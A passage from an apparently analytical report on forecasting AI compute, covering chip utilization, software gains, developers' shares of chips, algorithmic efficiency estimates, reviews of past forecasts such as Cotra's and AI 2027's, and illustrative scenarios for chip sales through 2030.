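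Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3.1 run, about one every three hours, but kept the GPUs training more than 90% of the time, so each interruption stopped training for less than about 19 minutes on average. If GPUs failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, an interruption would come about every 30 minutes, and losing 19 minutes each time would waste about 60% of the cluster's time. Clusters of that size are only practical if developers can recover much faster or keep training while they replace failed parts.

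Larger groups of closely linked chips reduce the communication problem because more of the traffic stays on fast links. The best measurements are for inference. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that each GPU in a 72-GPU GB200 rack generates almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server when each user gets 60 tokens per second. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappears because the batches are small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

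Software also has to use the links. In a later test with the model MiniMax M3, eight-GPU servers gave more output per dollar than the racks. Quilici and colleagues attribute this partly to missing software for spreading that model over many GPUs, and partly to the program that assigns requests to GPUs, which could become the bottleneck.

### Software gains on the same chips

SemiAnalysis reruns its InferenceX tests when the software changes, so the results show how much faster a chip gets without any change to the hardware. Patel and colleagues report these gains up to February 2026:

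| Hardware | Period | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | under 2 months | almost 2× |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4 months | up to 2×, at some speeds per user |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | just over a month | 1.2× in maximum output |
| Nvidia H200 | 4 months | none |

The newest chips gained the most. The H200 had little left to gain because it was already close to its theoretical limit on this test. The MI355X can't keep doubling every two months, which would mean 64-fold growth in a year, because better software only brings a chip closer to a fixed peak.

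AgentX, the agentic version of the benchmark, replays recorded coding sessions, including the pauses between requests. The long contexts exposed problems that short tests had missed, and single fixes sometimes had large effects:

- Some GPUs kept reading new prompts while others waited to generate text. Forcing them to take turns raised output by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.
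- Moving caches to ordinary server memory, instead of discarding and recomputing them, raised output by 82%.
- One program was preparing new GPU code for almost every context length. Making the code work for any length raised output by 27%.

These gains can't be multiplied together, because they come from different models, chips and programs. Some also came only from fixing software that had never worked well for long contexts.

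Software can distort comparisons between chip generations too. Nvidia reports that on AgentX, a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200s when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, but up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is larger, which puts the H200 at a disadvantage because it has less memory. But Quilici and colleagues point out that developers haven't focused on tuning Kimi K3's software for the H200's generation. Some of the 80-fold gap is therefore due to differences in software tuning rather than better hardware.

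The simplest assumption for a forecast is that utilization doesn't grow. Each chip generation starts with immature software, and its utilization improves for a year or so, but by then operators are installing the next generation. As long as the fleet keeps turning over at a similar pace, its average utilization should stay roughly the same.

### How the world's chips divide among companies

Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The next table shows how many H100e the five best-equipped developers used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The shares assume a world total of 16 million.

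| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the total, or about half if only 12 million H100e were running. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, systems that select advertisements and posts, and other uses.

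The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend much more on guesswork, because neither parent company says exactly how it divides its chips.

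A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while. OpenAI's grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total grew about 3× in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and grew 4× a year while the world total grew 3×, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. Extrapolating much further would have them using more chips than exist, so their growth would have to slow to the world rate unless the world's production sped up.

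### From a fleet to one training run

Developers also divide their own chips between research and serving users. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that this share equated to roughly 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. That many chips could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, six times the compute of Grok 4's record training run. Most of a research fleet's capacity must therefore go to work outside a single record-setting run, such as experiments, smaller models and reinforcement learning.

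A single training run can use a small share of a company's installed compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, or about 2% of the roughly 830,000 H100e it had at the end of that year. It later built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs.

The largest training run can shrink even while the total stock of chips grows. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The world's total compute sets an upper limit on the largest run, but forecasting that run's size requires the trend in compute used per training run. Forecasters can then use chip supply to check how long that trend can continue.

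### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency use data on past models. One approach is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least training compute, and measure how fast that amount falls. Another is to fit an equation to many models at once.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the second approach. It models capability as a constant *k* times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the model's algorithms. *k* is 0.18 among the LLaMA models, and the quality term of leading models rises by 0.30 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5 times as much compute each year. This estimate is sensitive to *k*, because the less extra compute helps, the more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Using the LLaMA 2 models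 instead gives 4× a year, with a 95% interval of 1× to 10×.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates close to this one. Epoch AI estimated that the required training compute halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× a year. Gundlach and colleagues found about 3× by taking the fall in the price of open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach's is derived from prices.

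The highest well-known figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given score on an index of benchmarks. On a weighted average over many scores, this amount falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58×. The rate differs considerably between scores, and three of the scores mentioned in the paper's discussion imply only 16× to 26× a year.

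The catch-up rate measures how quickly developers can match a level of performance that others have already reached. These developers can train on the output of stronger models, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance while using 3% of its training compute, but training it required BERT. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier's effective compute grows. It is more useful for predicting how soon a small developer can match today's best models.

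Anson Ho, who reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI, puts the rate at about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The interval is wide partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks don't stay useful for long, and some developers tune their models to do well on them. Ho's own earlier work also assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times lower.

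Ho also finds a rate of 10× a year hard to reconcile with how little models have changed. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a roughly million-fold gain, yet their designs are broadly similar. He thinks better training data explains much of the progress. In that case, the rate depends partly on how much developers spend on data, and cheaper chips or more researchers may not affect it the way they would affect a rate of invention.

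### What the factor does to a forecast

The table compares five years of growth in algorithmic efficiency with the hardware trends from earlier sections.

| Factor | Yearly growth | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.04–1.11× | 1.2–1.7× |
| 16-bit speed per die | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Computing capacity sold | 2.5× | 98× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, low estimate | 3× | 243× |
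| Algorithmic efficiency, Ho's best guess | 10× | 100,000× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, catch-up estimate | 60× | 780 million× |

Assuming an algorithmic factor of 10× a year instead of 3× raises the five-year forecast of effective compute about 410-fold, which is more than all the expected growth in the capacity sold. Better forecasts of transistors, memory or packaging could not make up for that uncertainty. Forecasters should give delivered compute and effective compute separately, so that readers can change the algorithmic factor without redoing the hardware forecast.

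### Counting the same gain twice

A forecast can count the gain from shorter number formats twice, once in the hardware factor and once in the algorithmic factor. Suppose the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls 12-fold: 2× from faster hardware at the same precision, 2× from a move from 8 to 4 bits, and 3× from better algorithms. A researcher who removes only the gain from faster hardware will report an algorithmic gain of 6×. If a forecaster then multiplies this by the 4× growth in peak speed from older chips running in 8 bits to newer ones running in 4, the total is 24×, twice the true gain. Benchmark comparisons can also combine the gain from shorter formats with other hardware gains. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 rack outperformed H100s by up to 100 times when it ran in 4 bits and the H100s in 8, but by up to 65 times when both ran in 8.

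Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, cause a similar problem. They need fewer operations than dense models to reach the same performance, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency based on training FLOP already include this saving. A forecaster who measures a chip by how many tokens it generates with a sparse model, then multiplies by algorithmic efficiency, counts the saving twice. Using total instead of active parameters can also inflate utilization. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, and using the total in the MFU formula would give an impossible 627% of the 16-bit peak.

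Overlap is hardest to remove when a method helps more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. In its experiments, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper estimates that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress gave a total gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have given.

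Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this can mislead a researcher who uses an old design as the reference. One improvement made years ago looks larger every time developers scale up, and the researcher can mistake this for a steady stream of new ideas. The figures above imply that the advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. With training compute growing 5× a year, measured efficiency would then rise almost 2× a year with no new algorithms. If compute growth fell to 2.9× a year, the rise would slow to about 1.6×. A forecaster who treated the two factors as independent would miss this slowdown and overestimate effective compute about threefold after five years.

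These numbers come from small experiments, all below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds at the size of a frontier run. Even if it does, a forecast with 2026 as its base year compares future models with today's transformers, so transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs no longer counts as a gain. Only new methods and better data can raise algorithmic efficiency from that starting point, and they may do so more slowly than past rates suggest.

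## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Some published forecasts of AI hardware estimate how fast a chip can get before transistors stop shrinking, others project the price of computation, and more recent ones estimate how many chips factories can make and how many power stations can run. Several are now old enough to check against actual results.

### A ceiling on GPU speed

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers considered 21 features that might predict a GPU's speed and kept two: the number of cores and the process size, which is the number in the node's name in nanometres. Together these explain 95% of the variation in the logarithm of peak 32-bit speed:

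$$\log_{10}(\text{FLOP/s}) = 10.07 + 0.919\,\log_{10}(\text{cores}) - 0.397\,\log_{10}(\text{process size})$$

For the A100, with 6,912 cores and a 7 nm process, the formula gives 18 trillion operations per second, close to the actual 19.5 trillion. The H100 is a harder test because it came out after the data ends. For its 16,896 cores and 5 nm-class process, the formula gives 47 trillion, but the actual figure is 67 trillion.

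The researchers then extended the trends in both features. The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years, and process size had halved every 4.8 years. In the model, process size stops shrinking at a randomly drawn value, usually between 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, a chip can gain speed only by dividing its transistors among more cores, until the cores are as small as is practical. The smallest cores in the data had 600,000 transistors each. The median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033. Speed levels off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sometime between 2027 and 2035.

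The dates depend on treating process size as a real length. The researchers knew it wasn't one, but found that it had closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension. That correlation is a risky basis for a physical limit. TSMC's A14, planned for 2028, would count as 1.4 nm, near the middle of the model's range of limits, although its transistors will be much larger than that.

The forecast could still prove right for 32-bit arithmetic. The B200 does about 80 trillion operations per second, just below the range predicted for the plateau, and AMD rates its MI300X at 163 trillion, just inside it. But AI developers mostly use matrix units and shorter number formats, which the model excludes.

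| Chip and type of arithmetic | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Relative to top of predicted plateau |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 32-bit without matrix units | 67 | 0.07 |
| H100, 16-bit without matrix units | about 130 | 0.13 |
| H100, 16-bit with matrix units | 989 | 1.0 |
| H100, 8-bit with matrix units | 1,979 | 2.0 |
| B200, 4-bit with matrix units | 9,000 | 9 |
| Rubin, 4-bit with matrix units | 35,000 | 35 |

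The H100 reached the top of the predicted range in 2022 if its matrix units are counted. In the same number format, these units make it more than seven times as fast as it would be without them.

The model also leaves out 3D designs such as the MI300X, which reached the plateau by stacking eight compute dies on four base dies. Epoch AI argued that larger chips would change the result little. It cited Pollack's rule, by which speed grows with the square root of area, so ten times the area would give only 3.2 times the speed. But that rule applies to making a single processor core more complex, and a GPU can use extra area for more cores that work in parallel. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, mainly because it has two dies. Epoch AI's other argument, that a larger GPU doesn't by itself make an operation cheaper, still holds.

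Two other results are reasons for caution. The researchers projected that the median GPU will become faster than the top GPU, at up to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is impossible, and it happens because median GPUs had been improving faster and the model extends both trends. The article also estimates that the fastest GPUs will deliver 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but that is the output of a whole GPU over three years (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 95 million seconds). At a price of $10,000, the correct figure would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

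### Cotra's price projection

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model projected the price of computation, without requiring a forecast of any particular chip. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years at first, then level off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement. She also listed gains that could add up to a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years:

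| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3× |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including shorter number formats and better links | 6× |
| Research costs spread over longer product lives | 2× |
| Purchase costs spread over longer use | 2× |
| Economies of scale and further specialization | 2× |
| Product | 144× |

This is 1.28× a year, slightly slower than doubling every 2.5 years (1.32× a year). Cotra thought the price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model, but it has held up well. Epoch AI's long-run estimate since the early 2010s is also a doubling every 2.5 years, though growth since 2023 has been faster, at 1.49× a year.

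The gains have not come in the proportions Cotra listed. Chip designers may already have used up the sixfold gain from specialization. Between the A100 and Rubin, 16-bit speed per transistor doubled, and moving from 16 to 4 bits gives at least another factor of four. The savings from longer product lives have hardly begun, because Nvidia still introduces new designs every couple of years and earns a large profit on each chip. Cotra's estimate of a threefold gain from transistors in 20 years looks about right so far, since it equals 1.06× a year, close to the 1.07× expected for chip density.

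Her projection is less useful for predicting what developers pay in a given year. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, although chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. When demand exceeds supply, owners can charge more for the same hardware.

Cotra also assumed that chips would achieve about a third of their peak speed, which is close to the 35% average for Llama 3.1 405B. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a gain of 1.26 to 1.41× a year. The low estimate in the previous section is 3× a year. Over six years, her rates give a gain of 4 to 8×, while 3× a year gives about 730×. The studies measure progress in different ways, but the gap is so large that a forecast of effective compute based on her numbers would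 have been much too low, despite its accurate price trend.

### How much denser can transistors get?

Epoch AI also describes a 2021 forecast by the writer Veedrac, who argued that transistor density could probably rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers could stack dies without losing much space to wiring and power.

Four years later, maximum chip density had risen only about 35%, or 1.08× a year. At that rate, a 20-fold gain would take 40 years and a 100-fold gain about 61. The forecast could still be right, since the room for such gains may exist even if the industry is slow to use it. But someone who expected density to grow rapidly because the physical limits were far away would have been wrong.

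The semiconductor industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems once projected that half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next, would reach 8 nm in 2028. It now projects 2033. The delay might mean that shrinking features has become too hard, or that manufacturers can postpone it because backside power and advanced packaging offer easier gains.

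Memory has developed differently than physical limits alone would suggest. SRAM cells stopped shrinking, so whole chips have improved less than logic density would imply. DRAM density has kept growing at roughly 2× a decade, which is slow but better than the standstill some people expected in 2021. Several new types of memory that looked promising then have made little progress, and the best known, 3D XPoint, is no longer in production. Memory makers have instead met demand from AI mostly with larger stacks of ordinary DRAM. The existence of many possible replacements for a technology is therefore weak evidence that one will arrive soon.

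### Can training keep growing until 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing about 4× a year until 2030. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible. This is about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
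|---|---|
| Power, one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The range for data is wide because text from the web would probably not be enough. The researchers estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP if developers increase model size and data together. A larger run would require images and video, repeated data, or text generated by other models.

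The study based its power estimate on the 27 MW used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It projected that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that training runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW. The study's central estimate was that the best-supplied US company could use about 8 GW.

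The doubling from 8-bit arithmetic is doubtful because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth used it without getting more operations per second from each GPU. Without the doubling, the run would need about 11 GW, more than the study's projection for one company. Faster improvement in chip efficiency could make up some of the difference.

Supply has grown faster than the study expected. It estimated from utilities' forecasts that AI data centers in the United States might have about 30 GW of power in 2030. According to Europe 2031, the world had about 30 GW at the start of 2026. If two-thirds of that was in the United States, the country already had about 20 GW, or two-thirds of the 2030 estimate. TSMC was planning to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year, but nearly doubled it in 2025. The study also calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world total of about 100 million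 H100e if one developer could get 20% of them. The world had 20 million at the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5× a year would bring the total to 100 million in late 2027.

The researchers expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chip production, but in late 2026 memory and packaging were probably limiting total chip sales more than power was. That could still change by 2030, and power may limit a single very large training run before it limits the world's total.

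Growth in training compute has not sped up with the supply. Growth of 4× a year from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 would give a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. The largest run Epoch AI listed at that time was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3.8× a year from that mid-2026 level. Developers have published little about their recent runs, so a larger one may already exist.

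### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips, a training run can't be arbitrarily large, because some of its steps have to happen one after another. It must finish one batch before starting the next, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in order.

Epoch AI estimates that a matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds and that sharing the result among eight linked GPUs takes another 9.2. Each layer requires four such multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a batch takes at least 110 microseconds per layer (8 × 13.7).

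The next step is to relate the number of layers and batches to the size of the model. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters trains on 20*N* tokens, a common rule for making good use of compute, and that its number of layers is *cN*<sup>1/3</sup> for some constant *c*. With batches of *B* tokens and a minimum time *t* per layer, training takes

$$T = \frac{20N}{B} \times cN^{1/3} \times t.$$

The run's total compute is 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². Solving for *N* gives

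$$\text{maximum compute} = 120\left(\frac{TB}{20ct}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Doubling the batch size or halving the latency would therefore raise the limit by a factor of 2.8.

Epoch AI finds a limit of 700 trillion parameters and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP for a nine-month training run with batches of 60 million tokens and 120 microseconds per layer. This run would have about 233 million batches, leaving 0.1 seconds for each, enough for about 850 layers. That may be too few, because Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and scaling that number by the cube root of model size gives about 1,500. With those proportions, the limit would fall to about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

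Communication between servers lowers the limit further. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates a latency of 400 microseconds per layer and a limit of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The formula above gives about 10³¹ FLOP when only the latency changes. The study's final range starts lower, at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but it assumes that larger models can use larger batches, an assumption the researchers call speculative.

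Spreading a training run across the country adds delay, but not enough to change the result. Signals would take about 110 milliseconds to synchronize data centers on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. Bandwidth matters more. With one current network switch at each site, exchanging updates for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Operators can avoid this limit by using many switches in parallel.

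No developer has tested the latency limit. Even the low end of its range is about 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and 15 times that of the training run forecast for 2030.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for AI 2027 in April 2025 covers the world's whole stock of AI chips. It multiplies two growth rates:

$$1.35 \text{ (chip efficiency)} \times 1.65 \text{ (chip production)} \approx 2.25 \text{ a year}$$

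The first rate extends a historical trend in performance. The second comes from packaging and HBM capacity, which Dean expected to double each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. This gives a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

Epoch AI has since estimated that designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, that the stock tripled that year, and that the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The other numbers in the right-hand column below follow from these three.

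| | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 6.7 million |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Growth of stock in 2025 | 2.1× | 3× |
| Growth of yearly additions | 2.2× | 2.7× |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, but partly because two errors offset each other. It started from a larger stock and assumed slower growth. Some of the difference in the starting stock arises because Epoch AI's sales data leave out older chips. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers.

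The comparison also depends on which chips count as available. If the forecast covered only chips already running, which totaled 12 to 16 million H100e, it was 12 to 50% too high.

Dean's errors in the two growth rates also partly cancelled. He expected Rubin to perform 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its specification is 4,000 trillion. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per die grew about 1.2× a year instead of 1.35×. But production grew faster than he assumed, because TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025.

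The power forecast was much less accurate. Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of what Europe 2031 estimates they had. He assumed about 0.75 kilowatts for each new H100e that year, but an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. Newer chips need less per H100e, but the average was still above his figure.

The total for 2026 will probably exceed the forecast of 40 million H100e. If designers sell 2.5 times as much computing capacity as in 2025, they will add about 33 million H100e and bring the stock to 53 million. The forecast would be right only if sales grew to about 1.5 times their 2025 level.

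Dean also expected compute to become more concentrated, with OpenAI's share rising from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% by the end of 2027 if it remained the leading company. Epoch AI's estimate of 11% at the end of 2025 is consistent with this forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts and found that compute growth was mostly on pace, while progress across all its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The possible exception on compute was the size of the largest training run. The group's best guess is that no run had exceeded the compute of GPT-4.5, from February 2025, although Epoch AI's list puts Grok 4 first. Either way, the world's stock of chips was easier to predict than how much of it a developer would use for one model.

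### Growth that slows by 2031

A constant growth rate eventually runs into some limit. AI 2027 forecast that wafer supply would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year after 2027. Europe 2031 extends this reasoning and forecasts that growth in data center capacity, measured in gigawatts, will fall from about 2.2× a year now to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV lithography machines is limited.

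The forecast relies on newer work by the AI Futures Project, which cut its estimate for 2030 from 435 GW to 300 GW. An apparent earlier version of the Europe 2031 page explains that the last year comes from a logistic curve, which levels off as it nears a ceiling. This gives 373 GW in 2031. A simple calculation comes very close to both numbers. It starts with 30 GW in 2026 and lowers the growth rate by the same proportion each year:

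| Start of year | Capacity (GW) | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 2.20× |
| 2027 | 66 | 1.91× |
| 2028 | 126 | 1.66× |
| 2029 | 209 | 1.44× |
| 2030 | 301 | 1.25× |
| 2031 | 376 | |

If growth stayed at 2.2×, capacity would reach about 1,550 GW in 2031, more than all US power plants can produce today. Some slowdown is therefore very likely, but its timing is uncertain. Growth could stay high for longer if more than half of EUV capacity went to AI, while a memory shortage could slow it sooner.

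Computing power grows faster than these rates because newer chips do more computation per watt. If the efficiency of the installed chips improves 1.3 to 1.4× a year, growth of 1.25× in gigawatts means 1.6 to 1.75× in FLOP/s. Today's 2.2× growth in gigawatts becomes about 3×, which matches the growth in H100e in 2025. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between countries. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because its chips are less efficient.

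Investors could slow the growth of compute even if factories can supply enough chips, and a forecast based only on supply would miss this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check the returns before paying for the next one. Larger projects take longer to build, so the steps will get longer. If a tenfold step takes 18 months, compute grows 4.6× a year, but if it takes three years, growth falls to 2.2× a year.

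### A separate model for each architecture

All these forecasts assume that AI chips are roughly similar to GPUs, which may not remain true. SRAM-based chips such as Groq's don't use HBM, so a forecast of HBM supply doesn't help predict how many Groq can make. Etched is designing a chip with a transformer's operations built into its circuits, and FuriosaAI's chips use a more general operation than matrix multiplication. d-Matrix's chips do arithmetic in or near memory to use less energy moving data. These designs may not improve at the same rate as GPUs.

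One alternative is to forecast each architecture separately. The forecaster would identify what limits it in three areas: the chip's design, the process of designing and manufacturing it, and the way operators use it. For Cerebras, the main limit might be how many wafer-sized chips TSMC can make. For Groq, it might be SRAM density and the number of chips a large model needs. For GPUs, it might be low utilization. The forecaster would then estimate the effect of removing that limit.

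This approach can also account for changes before they appear in chip specification trends. Nvidia's Bill Dally has said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. If such tools shorten chip design as a whole, specialized chips will become cheaper to develop and companies can try more of them.

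The main argument against separate models is that GPU-like chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, will probably dominate until about 2028. Suppose other designs provide 2% of computing capacity today and grow 5× a year, while the rest grows 2.5×. A forecast that applied 2.5× annual growth to all capacity would underestimate the total by only 6% after two years, but by 38% after five.

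Separate models also need more data than a single trend, and little exists for new architectures. The models can't be fully independent, because most of these chips compete for the same leading-edge wafers. So far the approach is a plan for making forecasts and has no track record. It would be most useful for inference, where differences in memory matter most.

### Which forecast to use for which period

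Supply-chain forecasts are the best choice for the next one or two years. Factories take years to build, so most of the capacity that will make chips in that period already exists or is under construction. The 2025 forecast shows that this method can get the total about right even when its component estimates are wrong. The growth rates it uses need regular updates, since both the 2025 forecast and Epoch AI's 2024 study underestimated how fast manufacturers would expand.

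A supply-chain forecast for three to five years ahead should include a slowdown in growth, as Europe 2031 does. It should also give a range of dates for the slowdown, because one more year of 2.2× growth before it begins would raise 2031 capacity in the table above by about three-quarters, from 376 to about 660 GW. From about 2028, the forecaster should add separate estimates for any new architecture that has gained a noticeable market share.

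Over longer periods, a price trend like Cotra's is more reliable than a forecast of particular chips, because the trend can continue even when the source of improvement changes. It needs a separate forecast of spending, but spending also affects prices, since chip sales pay for much of the research that makes the next chips better. If spending on AI chips levels off, prices may fall more slowly than they have in the past.

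Physical limits are useful for checking other forecasts, but they don't give useful dates over any time horizon. If a price trend requires transistors 1,000 times as dense as today's, the forecaster has to explain where the improvement beyond the physical limit will come from.

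## A worked forecast and its margin of error

This section's forecast estimates the AI compute that chip designers will sell each year from 2026 to 2030, measured in H100e. It is illustrative because several inputs are assumptions. Changing them shows which ones affect the forecast most.

### Checking the growth rate against supply

TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. Suppose that the supply of silicon keeps pace and that each unit of silicon provides 1.4 times as much compute each year. Sales then grow by

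$$1.8 \times 1.4 \approx 2.5 \text{ a year},$$

which is the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

This agreement is weak evidence. The 1.4 is an assumption, and anyone who already knew the measured rate of 2.5 could get 1.4 by dividing by 1.8. The 1.4 is also the growth per package from the H100 to Rubin. Using the growth per die, 1.2×, gives only 2.2× a year. Other pairs of factors, such as 2.1 × 1.2, also give 2.5 but imply that AI needs many more wafers.

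The 1.8 is one supplier's plan for the next few years, while the 2.5 describes past sales. Comparing capacity and sales over the same period is fairer. Based on the midpoints of analysts' estimates, TSMC's average CoWoS capacity was about 2.1 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. Designers sold about 2.7 times as much compute, so compute per unit of packaging rose about 1.3×. Customers were switching to Blackwell that year, so even 1.3× may be too high for a typical year.

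### Three cases

All three cases start from 33 million H100e in 2026, which is 2.5 times the 13 million sold in 2025. They differ from 2027 on.

In the first case, trends hold and sales keep growing 2.5× a year.

In the second, density gains slow and HBM limits production. HBM supply in gigabytes grows by an assumed 1.6× a year, somewhat below the HBM market's 1.9× growth in dollars in 2025. Peak compute per gigabyte grows 1.1× a year, because dies speed up more slowly and designers keep adding memory. Over four years this compounds to 1.46×, slightly less than the gain from the B300 to Rubin alone. Compute sales therefore grow 1.76× a year (1.6 × 1.1).

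In the third case, EUV lithography machines limit growth in the supply of leading-edge wafers to 1.3× a year. AI chips used about 10% of these wafers in 2025. If sales of AI compute grow 2.5× a year and dies get 1.2× faster each year, that share rises to 16% in 2026, 26% in 2027 and 41% in 2028. The case assumes that phones and other products keep half the wafers, so AI reaches its limit in 2029. After that, AI compute can grow only as fast as wafer supply and die speed combined, or 1.56× a year.

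| Millions of H100e sold | Trends hold | HBM limits | Lithography limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2027 | 83 | 58 | 83 |
| 2028 | 206 | 102 | 206 |
| 2029 | 516 | 180 | 390 |
| 2030 | 1,290 | 317 | 610 |

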